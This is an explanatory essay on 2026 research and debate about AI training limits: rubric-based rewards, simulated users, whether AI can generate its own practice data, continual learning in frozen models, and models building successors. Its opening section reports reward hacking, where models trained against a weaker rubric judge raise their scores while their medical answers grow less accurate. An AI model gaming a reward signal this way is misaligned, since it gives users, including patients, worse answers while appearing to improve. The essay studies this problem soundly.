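In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways rubric scores go wrong, one of which is that the judge misapplies the rubric. They trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used three stronger models as a reference panel. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to mark as met. In medicine, all three panel models rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% later. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

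In the other, the judge applies the rubric well, but the rubric leaves something out. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to verified correctness or the absence of a fault. This is hard to avoid because it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could mislead.

The three panel models favoured the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger judge over the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but favoured the original model's on 78.4% when they compared answers without them. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The panel consists of AI models, not doctors, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that its decisions on individual criteria matched those of human experts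 about as well as experts match one another.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the same process over time in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on medical rubrics and tested it on separate medical questions. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from the stronger judge fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

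Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. A model that learns to open every answer with a neat summary can earn credit for being "well-organized" whatever the answer contains, and ignoring criteria at random makes that credit less reliable. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over the last third of training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, and peak scores hardly changed, so the method slows the damage from over-training but doesn't help the model learn much more from the rubric.

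Training on rubrics can make a model meet an expert's standards more often than the expert does, but a correct idea earns no credit if nobody thought to list it. A diagnosis that is better than the reference answer might even lose marks for disagreeing with it.

### Simulated users and real outcomes

When work depends on how other people respond, developers can have a language model play those people. In customer service, the simulated customer might have a private goal, such as a refund, and limited patience. After the conversation, a program checks whether the agent issued the right refund. Developers can run thousands of these conversations in the time one real complaint takes.

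The agent adapts to the simulation, including its mistakes. Suppose 30% of real customers leave after three questions, but simulated customers answer all ten. Training would then favour an agent that asks ten questions, which would get excellent results in simulation but lose those real customers.

Real outcomes avoid this problem. A deployed model can learn from whether a customer returns or a patient's symptoms clear up. The source of the score can make a large difference. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test based on real software repairs. Training on the maintainers' decisions would penalise faults that the tests miss, but it would require their time for every attempt.

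Outcomes are slow and noisy, though. Suppose a better management strategy raises a company's chance of surviving five years from 50% to 55%. One company's survival is almost no evidence of which strategy is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow about 1,560 companies using each strategy for five years.

When success cannot be checked quickly, developers will be tempted to reward earlier signs of it, such as quarterly profit. A manager can raise this quarter's profit by cutting research that would have paid off in six years. Rewarding an earlier sign allows more training but leaves more room for the sign to differ from the real goal.

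### Whether AI can make its own practice

Reed thinks that the need for real outcomes will hold back AI even after it can do AI research by itself. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He expects AI systems improving themselves in an isolated data centre to get better at tests without getting much better at the work those tests represent. In an essay on data bottlenecks published four months later, Forethought argues that AI can make better training data than people have, and that a shortage of data will delay progress but not stop it.

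Reed starts from the premise that skill in most fields requires practice in them. He points out that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. He also notes that Mechanize describes an environment as a week of one engineer's work to fix one observed failure. If practice carried over well between fields, developers wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time.

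Forethought agrees that trained networks generalise badly and that skills from reinforcement learning still seem to transfer only a little. But it distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered both games. Similarly, the transformer was designed for text but also works for sound, images and robot control. On this view, a learning method that AI invented for its own research could then be used to master one job after another.

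One reader of Reed's essay objected to his premise on different grounds, arguing that today's weak transfer might not last because models sometimes start to generalise suddenly after long training, an effect called grokking. That is possible, but nobody knows how much training such a change would take or whether it would happen across professions.

The two sides also disagree about how hard practice material is to get. Reed says that most writing describes a task without recording how someone did it. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, he compares training on text to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games. The model learns to give advice that sounds good, whether or not it works. He suspects that no AI company has data that would show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

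Forethought proposes collecting the missing records directly. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of every job. Skills specific to one role would take longer, because an AI would have to shadow the person doing it. Companies might refuse to share data that gives them a competitive advantage. Forethought replies that an AI company could train a private version of its model for each company, and that competition would put pressure on companies that refused.

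This plan is more convincing for reaching human competence than for exceeding it. Four months of recordings would show what people did, but not how most of their decisions turned out. An AI could learn to imitate a hospital director without learning which of her decisions were mistakes.

Reed argues that better algorithms can't help where no relevant data exists, since even a method that is 100 times more efficient learns nothing from zero examples. He also thinks that most past gains in efficiency came from better data. Forethought agrees that better data may explain a large part of those gains, and isn't sure how much more efficient training methods have become at using data. It is optimistic because humans prove that learning from few examples is possible, and because a large automated search could find new methods. Reed is right about zero examples, but few fields have no data at all.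 In fields with a little, a more efficient method would greatly reduce how much real-world practice a model needed.

They disagree most about simulation. Reed gives two reasons why AI can't simulate the practice it lacks. First, systems that don't yet understand a task can't measure whether they are improving at it. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. Customers may not know whether they would buy a new product until a company offers it to them, so no simulator can contain the answer beforehand. Reed traces this point to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring out knowledge that no planner has.

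Forethought agrees that data gets harder to improve once it reaches the "human-quality ceiling", roughly the level of the best demonstrations and tasks that developers can easily derive from experts and their work. Developers can hire experts or copy good software to reach that level, but AI has to produce the data beyond it. An AI could think for a long time to write a better demonstration than it could produce quickly, then train on the result so that it can give the better answer more easily. Forethought also argues that it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve the problem.

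That last claim is true of proofs and much software, but doubtful for medicine and false for many questions of strategy, where checking a plan can take as long as carrying it out. Forethought can partly avoid this objection because its argument relies on the claim mainly for AI research, where a company can try ideas on its own models. It expects the resulting learning methods to handle the other fields.

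Forethought estimates that working above the ceiling might make each step of progress take 50% longer. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. With the delay they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress would be slower but still accelerate. But if checking became harder at every stage, so that the steps took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would last 18 months and progress wouldn't accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect the percentage delay to stay constant, but nobody has measured it.

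It also predicts a temporary setback whenever AI invents a new technique. Models understand transformers partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. Whatever replaces the transformer will have no such material at first. AI could write it, but that takes time and computing power, and models often learn less from model-written text than from human text.

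Reed also objects that AI researchers can't tell a good general learning method from a bad one without a realistic range of problems to test it on. Forethought proposes that researchers develop a method on mathematics and coding, then test whether it also learns to play *World of Warcraft*, use specialised accounting software and navigate government IT systems. Success across such different tasks would be good evidence that the method would work on most jobs involving a computer. It would be weaker evidence about jobs where results take years, because all of these tasks give fast feedback.

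Neither Forethought nor Reed expects today's methods to produce broad superhuman ability from existing data. Forethought says that current algorithms would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible, but expects it to require slow and expensive work in the real economy, field by field. Even with a much better learning method, training would have to wait for results in the slowest fields. A thousand copies of a model could run a thousand companies for a year and pool what they learned, but the pooled data would not show how a decision turns out after five years.

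## Whether a model with frozen weights can learn what its data lacks

A hospital director who sees how last year's decisions turned out will probably judge this year's a little differently. A language model with frozen weights doesn't change in this way, but it can write notes on what happened and read them next time. Researchers disagree about whether notes can replace learning, especially when a task requires ideas that are missing from the training data.

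### Notes in place of learning

Many agents already keep notes. A coding agent can store instructions and lessons in a file that it reads at the start of each session. When a long session fills the context window (the text a model can process at once), the agent writes a summary and continues from that. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that memory files and summaries both pass compressed information to a later copy of the model. It predicts that this kind of memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, as models get better at finding details in long texts and developers train them to write better summaries.

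Steven Byrnes, who doubted in 2020 that a transformer could reason, argued in March 2026 that notes solve only part of the problem. He distinguishes information from knowledge. Notes keep a model from losing track of information, but a person who spends 20 years in a profession also gains new ways of understanding it. A 15-year-old who wanted to become a world expert could not replace those years with any notebook.

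Byrnes's examples of real continual learning are the human brain and programs such as AlphaZero, where each stage of learning builds on the one before. He imagines sealing a group of human geniuses in a virtual world for the equivalent of 100 years, and would expect them to come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doesn't expect this of language models with frozen weights, however long their context windows. He thinks future models might match the humans over one minute, because people can't learn much in a minute either.

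### Imitating a learner

Byrnes argues against the idea that a model could pick up the ability to learn by imitating the many traces of people learning in its pre-training data. His example is a deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games from the score. Suppose a transformer is trained on a million steps of the program playing Breakout, from its first random moves to skilled play. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue the game. The original program would keep improving over the next ten million moves, but Byrnes predicts that the transformer wouldn't.

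An imitator with unlimited computing power could search all possible programs for the one that matched the recording, then run it. A transformer has a much harder job, because it would have to reproduce, using only the temporary numbers it computes while processing text, what the other program achieved by changing its weights millions of times.

Some researchers have reported success at something similar, training transformers on recordings of other programs as they learn. Byrnes objects that this work confuses learning a strategy with learning how to learn. For example, someone who watches a friend spend an hour discovering an opponent's weak point can then win in five minutes by attacking it. A better test would stop the recording while the program was still improving and see whether the transformer went on to beat anything the program had done. Byrnes found no such result in the papers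 he read. A reader who thought one of the papers had shown this later agreed that they had misread a graph.

Another reader trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate a rule for choosing between slot machines. The network trained on runs of 50 choices and still learned successfully up to the 100th. This is a counterexample to the broadest form of the claim, but a modest one, because the rule needs only a few running totals.

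Byrnes calls his point narrow. He says it doesn't imply that language models are unintelligent or can't reach superintelligence. It also doesn't cover systems that keep updating their weights, since ordinary code outside the model would then do the learning.

### The linear algebra test

Byrnes proposes an experiment to show what he thinks frozen models lack. Developers would remove linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and everything derived from it from a model's training data, then freeze the model and put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further. No one had run the experiment when he described it.

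His prediction depends on how the subject's concepts build on one another. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers, not all zero, that the matrix just multiplies by a single number. If a matrix doubles the first number in a list and triples the second, it turns (1, 0) into (2, 0), so (1, 0) is an eigenvector. It turns (1, 1) into (2, 3), which isn't a multiple of (1, 1), so (1, 1) isn't one. Nobody can follow this definition without knowing what a matrix does to a list, and later theorems combine eigenvectors with other concepts that have their own prerequisites.

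Within a single pass through a transformer, information can only move from lower layers to higher ones. When layer 4 processes the 72nd token, it can use what lower layers computed for the 12th token, but not what layer 7 computed for that token. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps of understanding can build on one another in a single pass. Processing thousands of tokens in parallel doesn't remove this limit, because a step can't begin until the steps it depends on are finished. For example, the model has to understand matrices before it can start on eigenvectors.

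A human student doesn't have this limit, because her brain changes as she studies. After a few weeks, she recognises a matrix without effort and can concentrate on the next idea. The model's weights stay the same however many times it processes the same page.

### Whether written reasoning gets round the limit

A defender of transformers replied to Byrnes that written reasoning can carry results from the last layers back to the first. For example, a model might work out a useful way to think about matrices and write it down as a sentence, which its early layers could then process on the next pass. The defender also suggested that the model could store a compact representation of the new concept at the end of the sentence and use it when processing later tokens, much as it uses knowledge in its weights.

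This route has a bottleneck because each pass must compress its result into one token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a layer's output can consist of thousands of numbers. A model can compensate by writing more tokens, but it must put its new understanding into words that its early layers can use.

Byrnes answers that the model's notes amount to another textbook. Textbooks already explain the subject well, so a model that can't understand them in one pass will have the same trouble with its own notes. If a mathematician could send her notebook back in time to herself before she studied the subject, her younger self would still need weeks to learn it. Byrnes believes that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

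The defender thinks reinforcement learning might find such a text. It could reward a model for writing explanations suited to its own early layers, such as analogies with things it already knows. The model could also learn to write several explanations of one idea, notice when one isn't working and try another. The defender admits that this could be messy and extremely inefficient, but says people's progress in linear algebra was too. Another reply is that AI research may not need such deep new concepts. Statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed concepts, and a model that only uses those may be able to make many improvements.

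The two didn't resolve the question. Both expected current models to fail the linear algebra test, and the defender had become slightly less confident that a suitable text could exist for near-future models. A third participant found the serial-depth argument convincing, but wondered what would happen if the first layer could read the last layer's output for the previous token. If that small change would let a transformer learn, it isn't obvious why written reasoning couldn't have some of the same effect.

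Byrnes's claim that no text could work seems too strong. In each pass, a model only has to choose a useful next token, not understand a whole subject, and a problem broken into small enough steps may never require more than one new definition at a time. Byrnes accepts that a model could follow such steps mechanically but doesn't consider that understanding.

The amount of work this approach requires is a more serious problem. Suppose each new concept is defined by three simpler ones. A model that had to unpack everything would need 3 bottom-level definitions for a concept one level up, 243 for one five levels up and 59,049 for one ten levels up. Students avoid this because they no longer have to unpack a concept once they have learned it. Notes that tied an advanced concept directly to something familiar would also help, so the outcome depends on how often such shortcuts exist and whether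 a model can find them.

Byrnes also points to how current models behave. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which might be unnecessary if models could easily learn new concepts from context. Models are more likely to fail in unusual private codebases with many interlocking parts. Some people doing highly original work report that models get confused and return to familiar ideas. These observations fit his theory, but private code is also often badly documented, and original problems can be hard for other reasons.

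Successes are just as hard to interpret. When a reader mentioned that models complete eight-hour programming tasks in codebases they have never seen, Byrnes replied that this needn't involve learning, since a person who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks by recombining what they already knew. He may be right, but almost any success could be explained this way afterwards. The linear algebra test is valuable because it specifies in advance which concepts are new.

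### Ideas that a model has not copied

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "originary" if the person who has it formed it independently instead of copying it, even if others had it first. He argues that a child works out what a chair is largely without help and then attaches the word to it. He thinks language models copy the concept along with the word, and that people who ask whether general AI is close are really asking about the ability to form concepts independently.

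He doesn't expect models to learn this ability from text, because people seldom record how they make discoveries. Published mathematics leaves out most of the failed attempts, and even mathematicians who write about their own thinking can't observe the small judgements behind it. This argument is good for pre-training but weaker for reinforcement learning, where a model makes its own failed attempts and training reinforces whatever led to success. However, that may only improve the model's search among concepts it already has.

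Abram Demski replies that models are already somewhat creative and that their remaining weaknesses may not be fundamental. He cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. Transformers reached about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with changes to the architecture and repeated passes over the data. Demski takes this as evidence that the need for huge datasets comes more from current practice than from deep learning itself. Benson-Tilsen is unimpressed, because GPT-2 is far less capable than today's models. It is also far less capable than a person who has heard as much language as the BabyLM models were trained on, so the result shows that transformers can use data more efficiently, but not that they can form concepts as people do.

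The two also disagree about fixing weaknesses one at a time. A participant in one of their debates compared this to whack-a-mole and doubted that it would ever end. Demski answers that AI developers don't need every attempt to work, because they can try again after each failure. He adds that they don't have to fix everything themselves if models become good enough at AI research to speed up the rest. Benson-Tilsen expects this approach to produce systems that can do more and more tasks without becoming more creative, and so can't do much creative science.

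Mathematics is one place to look for new concepts from models. According to Byrnes in early 2026, mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had impressive achievements but hadn't produced useful new conceptual frames. More AI proofs won't necessarily change that assessment, because a proof can settle a famous question using only existing concepts. A definition that a model introduced and mathematicians adopted for their own work would be stronger evidence, since a good definition can reorganise a field even without settling a question. Such adoption could take years to become clear.

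### Models trained only on old text

Models trained only on old documents come closest to a real version of Byrnes's test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. The model isn't a test of linear algebra, because matrices date from the nineteenth century, but digital computers and programming languages should be new to it.

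The researchers tested several such models on short Python programming problems, with examples of other Python functions in the context window. Each model had 100 attempts per problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program was either a simple one-line answer, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

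In the most interesting case, the model was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. To write the decoding function, it copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood the idea of an inverse. That is possible, since old books discuss adding and subtracting. But a model that made this edit on only 2% of attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so one success is weak evidence of understanding.

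The results fit Byrnes's prediction better than its opposite. They don't settle the matter, because the models are small by current standards and their data is poor. Software that reads scanned pages makes many mistakes, and in controlled experiments, training on its raw output was only 30% as efficient as training on text transcribed by people. Basic cleaning raised this to 70%. The researchers also didn't train the models to reason at length about code, which is the method Byrnes's critics think might work.

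Later knowledge can also leak into the training data through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. The 13-billion-weight model had learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, despite a filter meant to remove such material. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a test for this leakage based on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The test measures how much probability a model assigns to a description of each event and whether it can recall the event when asked. If a model supposedly trained on text up to 1913 can name events from the 1940s, its training data probably includes later text.

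Researchers can't avoid the difficulty by telling a modern model to behave as if it lived in the past. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such an instruction doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge relates indirectly to the question.

Another project tried to teach new physics to a model trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, developers used reinforcement learning to make the model reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as radioactive decay. The model scored 0.58 on the project's physics test. This experiment addresses a different question from Byrnes's, because training changed the weights. The developers also knew which observations would matter, while physicists in 1900 had to discover that.

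A cleaner experiment would filter linear algebra out of modern data, train a model that can reason at length on the rest, and make two copies of it. One copy would stay frozen and receive linear algebra textbooks in its context window, while the other would train on them. If only the trained copy could extend the subject, the result would strongly support Byrnes's claim about frozen weights. If both failed, the cause would be something other than freezing. The filtering would be difficult because physics, statistics and computer graphics all depend on matrices.

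### Learning new rules from the context

Larger models can use some information they have never seen before. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with tasks that experts wrote around new or very obscure material, such as unfamiliar rules and procedures. To check that the tasks required this material, researchers removed the accompanying text from 1,000 of them. GPT-5.1, the best-performing model at the time, then solved only 0.9%. Success on the full tasks therefore comes almost entirely from what a model learns from the text provided.

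But unlike Byrnes's tasks, those in CL-bench mostly measure whether a model can find and follow new rules, which a model could do very well without being able to build one new concept on another. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced individual task requirements to their source and found that the supplied text or the task stated 71.6% of them explicitly, while only 2% had to be worked out from an example. The supplied texts average about 10,400 tokens, closer to a long chapter than to a shelf of textbooks.

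The same paper tested twelve existing methods for helping models use their context and found only limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt.

### Putting new knowledge into the weights

If notes aren't enough, another option is to keep training the model. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained two models further on machine-written textbooks covering background knowledge that certain documents assume. On multiple-choice questions about that background, the model with 1 billion weights improved from 43.8% to 54.5%, and the one with 7 billion improved from 68.6% to 72.7%. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but even the larger model missed more than a quarter of the questions after this training.

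Some developers already update models after release. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has used reinforcement learning on customers' coding sessions to update its model as often as every five hours. Most leading systems don't routinely learn this way, partly because it is unclear which parts of a session to reinforce. If a customer accepts a bad solution, training on that session makes bad solutions more common.

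Updates can also damage existing skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model stores many skills in overlapping sets of weights, so a change that improves one can make another worse. Xi and colleagues' agent avoided this, learning crafting without losing its skill at online shopping. Some methods limit the damage by updating only the weights that a new piece of data activates most.

Another common approach leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones, called a LoRA adapter. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers in a model contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter might change the whole grid using two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain only 65,536 weights. Developers usually train the adapter by gradient descent. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI introduced in February 2026, uses a second network to generate the adapter from a document almost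 instantly.

A reader cited this as evidence against Byrnes, who replied that it isn't what he means by continual learning. His serial-depth argument gives one reason to agree. The network that writes the adapter also has a fixed number of layers, so it may be unable to understand a subject that the main model can't understand in one pass. A system might get round this by absorbing one chapter, updating its weights and then reading the next chapter with the updated model, as a student does. Its adapters would also need enough capacity to hold a whole new field, and another reader thought current ones were too small.

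Agents can also change the software around a model. In one experiment, a coding agent raised its score on a software repair test from 17% to 53% by editing its own program. Such changes last and can make a model much more useful, but the model's weights stay the same, even when it reads a new textbook.

### How long a new paradigm might take

Suppose Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen are right, and today's architecture can't supply what is missing. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, argues that broadly superhuman AI would not necessarily be far away. He asks how large a change would be needed, and how often changes of that size occur.

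Sceptics disagree about how much of the current approach must change. Yann LeCun thinks the first general AI may use deep learning but won't be a language model, so in his view the field went wrong with the transformer in 2017. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, expects general AI to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander thinks general AI will very probably use neural networks, because the human brain is one.

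For the timing, he uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. One way to justify the rule is to assume that today falls at a random point between two breakthroughs. If the last one happened a years ago, the chance that the next comes within t years is

t / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula puts the chance of an equally important breakthrough at 25% (3/12) within three years and 50% within nine. Alexander makes the same calculation for modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. The formula also gives the chance of a larger change, comparable to the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network.

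| Last breakthrough of the required size | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander concludes that even people who want a new paradigm should give it about a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years. He considers this estimate cautious, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI is starting to help them. He also expects developers to put a new method to use soon after its discovery, because they now have the computing power to scale it up quickly. They spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building larger models.

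The calculation is a good reply to the claim that needing a new paradigm means waiting at least several decades. It is much less useful as a forecast, because it gives a 25% chance of a wait under three years and also a 25% chance of a wait over 27 years.

Its weakest premise is that the next breakthrough as large as the transformer would solve lasting learning. Lindy's law can at best estimate when an advance of that size will come, not what it will do, and the transformer itself left lasting learning unsolved. If only one in three such breakthroughs would solve it, the chance of a solution within three years falls from 25% to about 8%, ignoring the small chance of several breakthroughs in that time. The fraction may be higher than one in three, because researchers know about the problem and are working on it. But Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence needs several new ideas of a kind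 that most researchers never have even once. If so, the wait could be much longer.

Alexander goes further and suggests that if language models stopped improving, developers would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already had, then scale up a new paradigm, with progress continuing at its old pace. This requires one of those alternatives to work and investment to continue. Demski, who expects rapid progress, thinks growth in spending on computing may be hard to sustain after 2028 and can't continue past 2030 without something extraordinary happening. A later breakthrough would have plenty of existing computers to run on, but spending on new ones would be growing more slowly.

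## When a model trains its successor

A current model wouldn't need to learn on the job if it could build another system that does. It might not have to invent that system, because its training text could already contain instructions for building it.

### A recipe in the training data

Suppose someone writes complete instructions for building a broadly superhuman AI, including the code for a new learning method, a list of the data to gather and the hardware settings. An ordinary language model memorises the document during training. Developers then freeze the model's weights and ask it to build the best AI it can. It types out the code, rents the computers and starts the program. Months later, the program has produced a system that outperforms the best experts in most fields. Did fixed data and a current architecture yield that system?

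A small version of this is probably possible today. DeepMind published AlphaZero's method, and volunteers have written open programs that follow it, so a good coding model could probably write a working copy. With enough computing power, the copy would learn to beat every human at chess. The language model that wrote it might still play badly, and few people would call that model superhuman at chess.

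The recipe could also be a tiny part of the training text. If it took up 100,000 tokens out of 15 trillion, it would be one token in 150 million, so memorising it would change the average loss too little to detect. But models usually need to see a long document many times before they can reproduce it exactly, so a single copy might not be enough.

The case shows that a current model could be the last step before a broadly superhuman system. It doesn't show that a current architecture can itself be broadly superhuman, because the system that outperforms the experts is the successor, which may have a different architecture. If the successor's recipe calls for trials or new observations, as AlphaZero's does, its training data isn't fixed either.

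### Where the credit belongs

Credit for the successor could go to the model's weights, to the model together with its tools and computers, or to the whole process, including the people who wrote the recipe.

The weights stored a document, as a memory stick could have. Following stored instructions doesn't require understanding them. Byrnes points out that a language model can do anything in a trivial sense, because it could imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that follows a table of simple rules. One rule might be "if the current symbol is 1, write 0 and move left". The model would only have to look up the right rule at each step, so it could run an entire program without understanding what the program is for.

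The model, tools and computers together built the successor, but the learning happened in the training program, which would have worked the same way whoever started it. Byrnes makes this point about any system in which ordinary code gathers data and keeps updating a model's weights.

The people who wrote the recipe made the discovery. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up replies in a table. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length, so it always has a sensible reply. Block argued that the machine isn't intelligent and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

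Nobody could build Block's table. If a conversation had only ten sensible continuations at each of 100 points, the programmers would have to list 10^100 conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A training program might fit in a few megabytes because it doesn't list the successor's abilities. The successor acquires them while the program runs, just as AlphaZero learned moves its programmers had never thought of. So Block's argument is a good reason to deny credit to the model that recites the recipe, but not to doubt that its successor is intelligent.

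François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the ARC puzzle tests, distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system turns limited experience into skill at new tasks. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and both learn to solve 90% of a certain type of puzzle, the first after practising on a million of them and the second after practising on five. They are equally skilled, but by his definition the second is far more intelligent. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's remark that memorisation works as long as a system doesn't have to adapt to novelty.

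By this standard, the model in the thought experiment has one extraordinary skill, building one particular AI, and may be unable to build any other. The successor could still be highly intelligent if the recipe gave it an efficient way to learn.

Models and human researchers should be judged by the same standard, because human researchers follow recipes too. A graduate student who trains a network with published software didn't invent gradient descent, but she still earns credit for what she adds, such as noticing that the published settings fail on her data and finding better ones. Researchers can likewise measure what a model adds.

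### Telling recitation from ability

The simplest test of what the model contributed is to replace it with a script. If a ten-line program that copies the document into a file and runs that file produces the same successor, the model only stored the document.

Testers could also change the conditions so that the recipe fails. Suppose the code needs 70 gigabytes of memory on each chip and the testers supply chips with only 40, so the program crashes. A model that can only recite the recipe will run the program again, while a model that understands the code might divide the work among twice as many chips. The testers could also replace one of the data sources with a messier one. Success would show engineering ability, but it wouldn't show that the model could have devised the learning method itself, because programmers often have to fit code onto smaller chips and the web is full of solutions.

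Asking the model for an improvement tests that more directly. The testers might request a version that reaches the same ability with half the computing power. They would have to count the model's attempts, because trial and error sometimes works. If one random change in 200 helps, a model would need to try about 1,000 random changes to find five improvements, so a model that finds five in 20 attempts is clearly not guessing.

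How much new data and computing power the successor uses also matters. If it needs a million laboratory experiments, much of its knowledge comes from those experiments, while the original text supplied a plan. But if it becomes broadly superhuman by learning from exactly the same text as the original model, then that text contained enough information, and the problem was how transformers learn from it.

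Many realistic cases would fall between recitation and invention. The research literature contains thousands of proposed learning methods, most of which nobody has tried on a large scale. Suppose that one of 1,000 plausible proposals would work, and that testing each takes a month on a large computing cluster. A model that tested them in random order would need about 500 months on average. If it could first correctly rule out 990 of them, it would need between five and six. Ruling those out would take a good understanding of AI research, even though the model wouldn't have written the winning proposal.

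### Whether a clunky model would be enough

These distinctions matter less for predicting when superhuman AI will arrive. Vladimir Nesov, who argued earlier that AI companies need time to master reinforcement learning, says he can't find a convincing reason to rule out the successor route. He suggests that language models scaled up to 10^29 training operations might be clunky and unsuitable for many purposes, yet just good enough to develop a better architecture within another one or two years.

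Nesov's clunky system would include more than a single frozen model. The software around the model could train new versions for tasks as they came up, or train a new model on large collections of problems that earlier models had written and solved. A better learning algorithm would need far less computing power, but he thinks there might be enough for this wasteful approach.

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, even this plan's 10^29 operations would require about 580 trillion tokens, while Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock of public text at around 400 trillion. Developers would have to repeat text, use text written by models, or train on fewer tokens per weight.

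Some people who doubt that language models will become generally intelligent accept that the models might still invent something that does. In the forum exchange *Can you expand your argument why LLM will not reach AGI?*, one participant says that building superintelligence would take a billion copies of the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A sceptic replies that if those copies would invent a better AI paradigm, the two participants disagree less than it might seem.

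*Interesting tweet* relays a more confident forecast that comes close to the memorised-recipe case. The forecaster calls language models memorisation machines that can't make scientific discoveries, but also predicts that one of them will automate so much research and development that general AI will follow within six months. Both claims can be true only if the remaining research needs few discoveries, for example because the right method is already known and developers mainly need to build and test it. If general AI still needs a deep new idea, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks, a machine that can't make discoveries won't supply it.

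Nesov mainly argues that scaling could go either way and that no one can know the outcome in advance. Byrnes expects language models to stall before they transform the world, but says he holds that view less firmly than critics such as LeCun, Chollet and Marcus, so he and Nesov are closer than their positions suggest. But Nesov's argument is compatible with a 10% or a 60% chance of success, because failing to find a reason why something can't happen doesn't show how likely it is.

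In another discussion, he gives a more positive reason for taking the possibility seriously. He lists three obstacles that could stop transformers:

- They may learn too little from their context to do even slightly useful work on new material.
- They may need more examples than exist on new or rare subjects.
- Nobody may find a way to generate enough useful synthetic data.

Nesov argues that all three must hold for transformers to stall, because overcoming one could help overcome the others. For example, a model that learned only a little from its context might still write useful exercises about what it had read. Training on thousands of them could then make up for the lack of examples.

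The three obstacles probably aren't independent. If Byrnes is right that models can't build new concepts on one another in context, they will also struggle to write useful exercises about those concepts. So if each obstacle had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold could be close to 70%, compared with 34% if they were independent.

One participant objected that transformers can't produce useful synthetic data about unfamiliar problems. Nesov replied that a model can't create new observations but can reason about existing ones. He suggested that inferring an average of 1,000 claims for each observed statement might make a model as data-efficient as a human. No one knows whether most subjects allow that many correct and useful inferences, or whether a model could tell them from the mistakes.

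### Models that write their own exercises

Nesov also suggests that models may need only one narrow skill to keep improving, which is making good training tasks for themselves. People reading a textbook often notice questions they can't yet answer. A model could turn such questions into reinforcement learning tasks, train on them, and then return to the textbook with a better understanding and notice harder questions.

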